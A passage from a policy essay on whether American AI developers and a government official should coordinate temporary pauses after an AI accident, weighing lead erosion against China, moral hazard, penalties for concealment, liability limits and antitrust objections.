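American companies could still pause briefly if Chinese developers didn't join them. If the American lead is six months, or about 26 weeks, and Chinese developers keep going at the same speed, a six-week pause would reduce it to 20 weeks, and four such pauses would reduce it to two. The two governments would find it easier to share warnings than to agree on a pause, and they have already agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

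### Would developers become less careful?

Rescuing a failing developer could make lenders less careful, as critics said of the LTCM rescue. Officials could limit this by insisting that shareholders lose nearly everything first, as LTCM's owners did. They could also insist that rival developers pay to secure the models but not to repay the company's debts.

An expected joint pause also gives companies less reason to avoid accidents. If a careless company has to stop for six weeks after an accident while its rivals continue, it loses six weeks of its lead. If everyone has to stop, the careless company keeps its place, and its careful competitors lose six weeks of work because of its mistake. Alaga and Schuett's plan could have this effect, since one company's failed test would also stop work on similar models elsewhere. Developers might also rush to finish a training run if they thought a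 pause was coming.

The companies could agree that whoever caused the accident must stop for longer. If everyone else stopped for six weeks and that company stopped for twelve, it would again lose six weeks of its lead. But a company that expects to be punished has a reason to hide what happened, and Google was slow to disclose its model's break-ins even without such a rule. A workable rule would punish concealment much more severely than a promptly reported accident.

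Making developers pay for the harm they cause would help only up to a point, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and could remove the risk for $2 billion. The precaution would save the world $5 billion on average but the company's owners only $1 billion, so they would lose money by paying for it. For the largest risks, inspections and legal limits before an accident are therefore more useful than making the company pay afterward.

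### Should an official try?

Several companies say they want to slow down but fear doing so alone. A government could call a meeting with little effort. There, each company could hear its rivals commit and see which ones refused. Only a government can give them real legal protection. After a serious accident, the companies might have only days to act, while Congress would probably take months.

Critics have good reasons to distrust an arrangement among the leading developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown could keep the current leaders in front. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, argued that if AI is so important,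 a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write its rules while protected by an antitrust waiver. A government host would also depend heavily on the companies for evidence of the danger, much as the New York Fed relied on figures from LTCM's partners.

These objections apply mainly to lasting limits on development, which would give a small group power over its future competitors. They are much weaker against sharing information about a specific flaw or guarding a bankrupt company's model weights. Such emergency cooperation seems worth preparing for now, with a list of people to call, a legal review of what they may share, and a plan for moving a failing company's models to safety.

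Legislation would be better than a private agreement for a lasting slowdown, because it could bind every American developer and let smaller companies and the public argue about the terms. A voluntary pause makes more sense as a temporary measure after an accident, with a fixed end date, common inspectors and legal protection already in place. Without these, an official who called the companies together would be asking each of them to risk losing market share and being sued, with only its rivals' promises to rely on.
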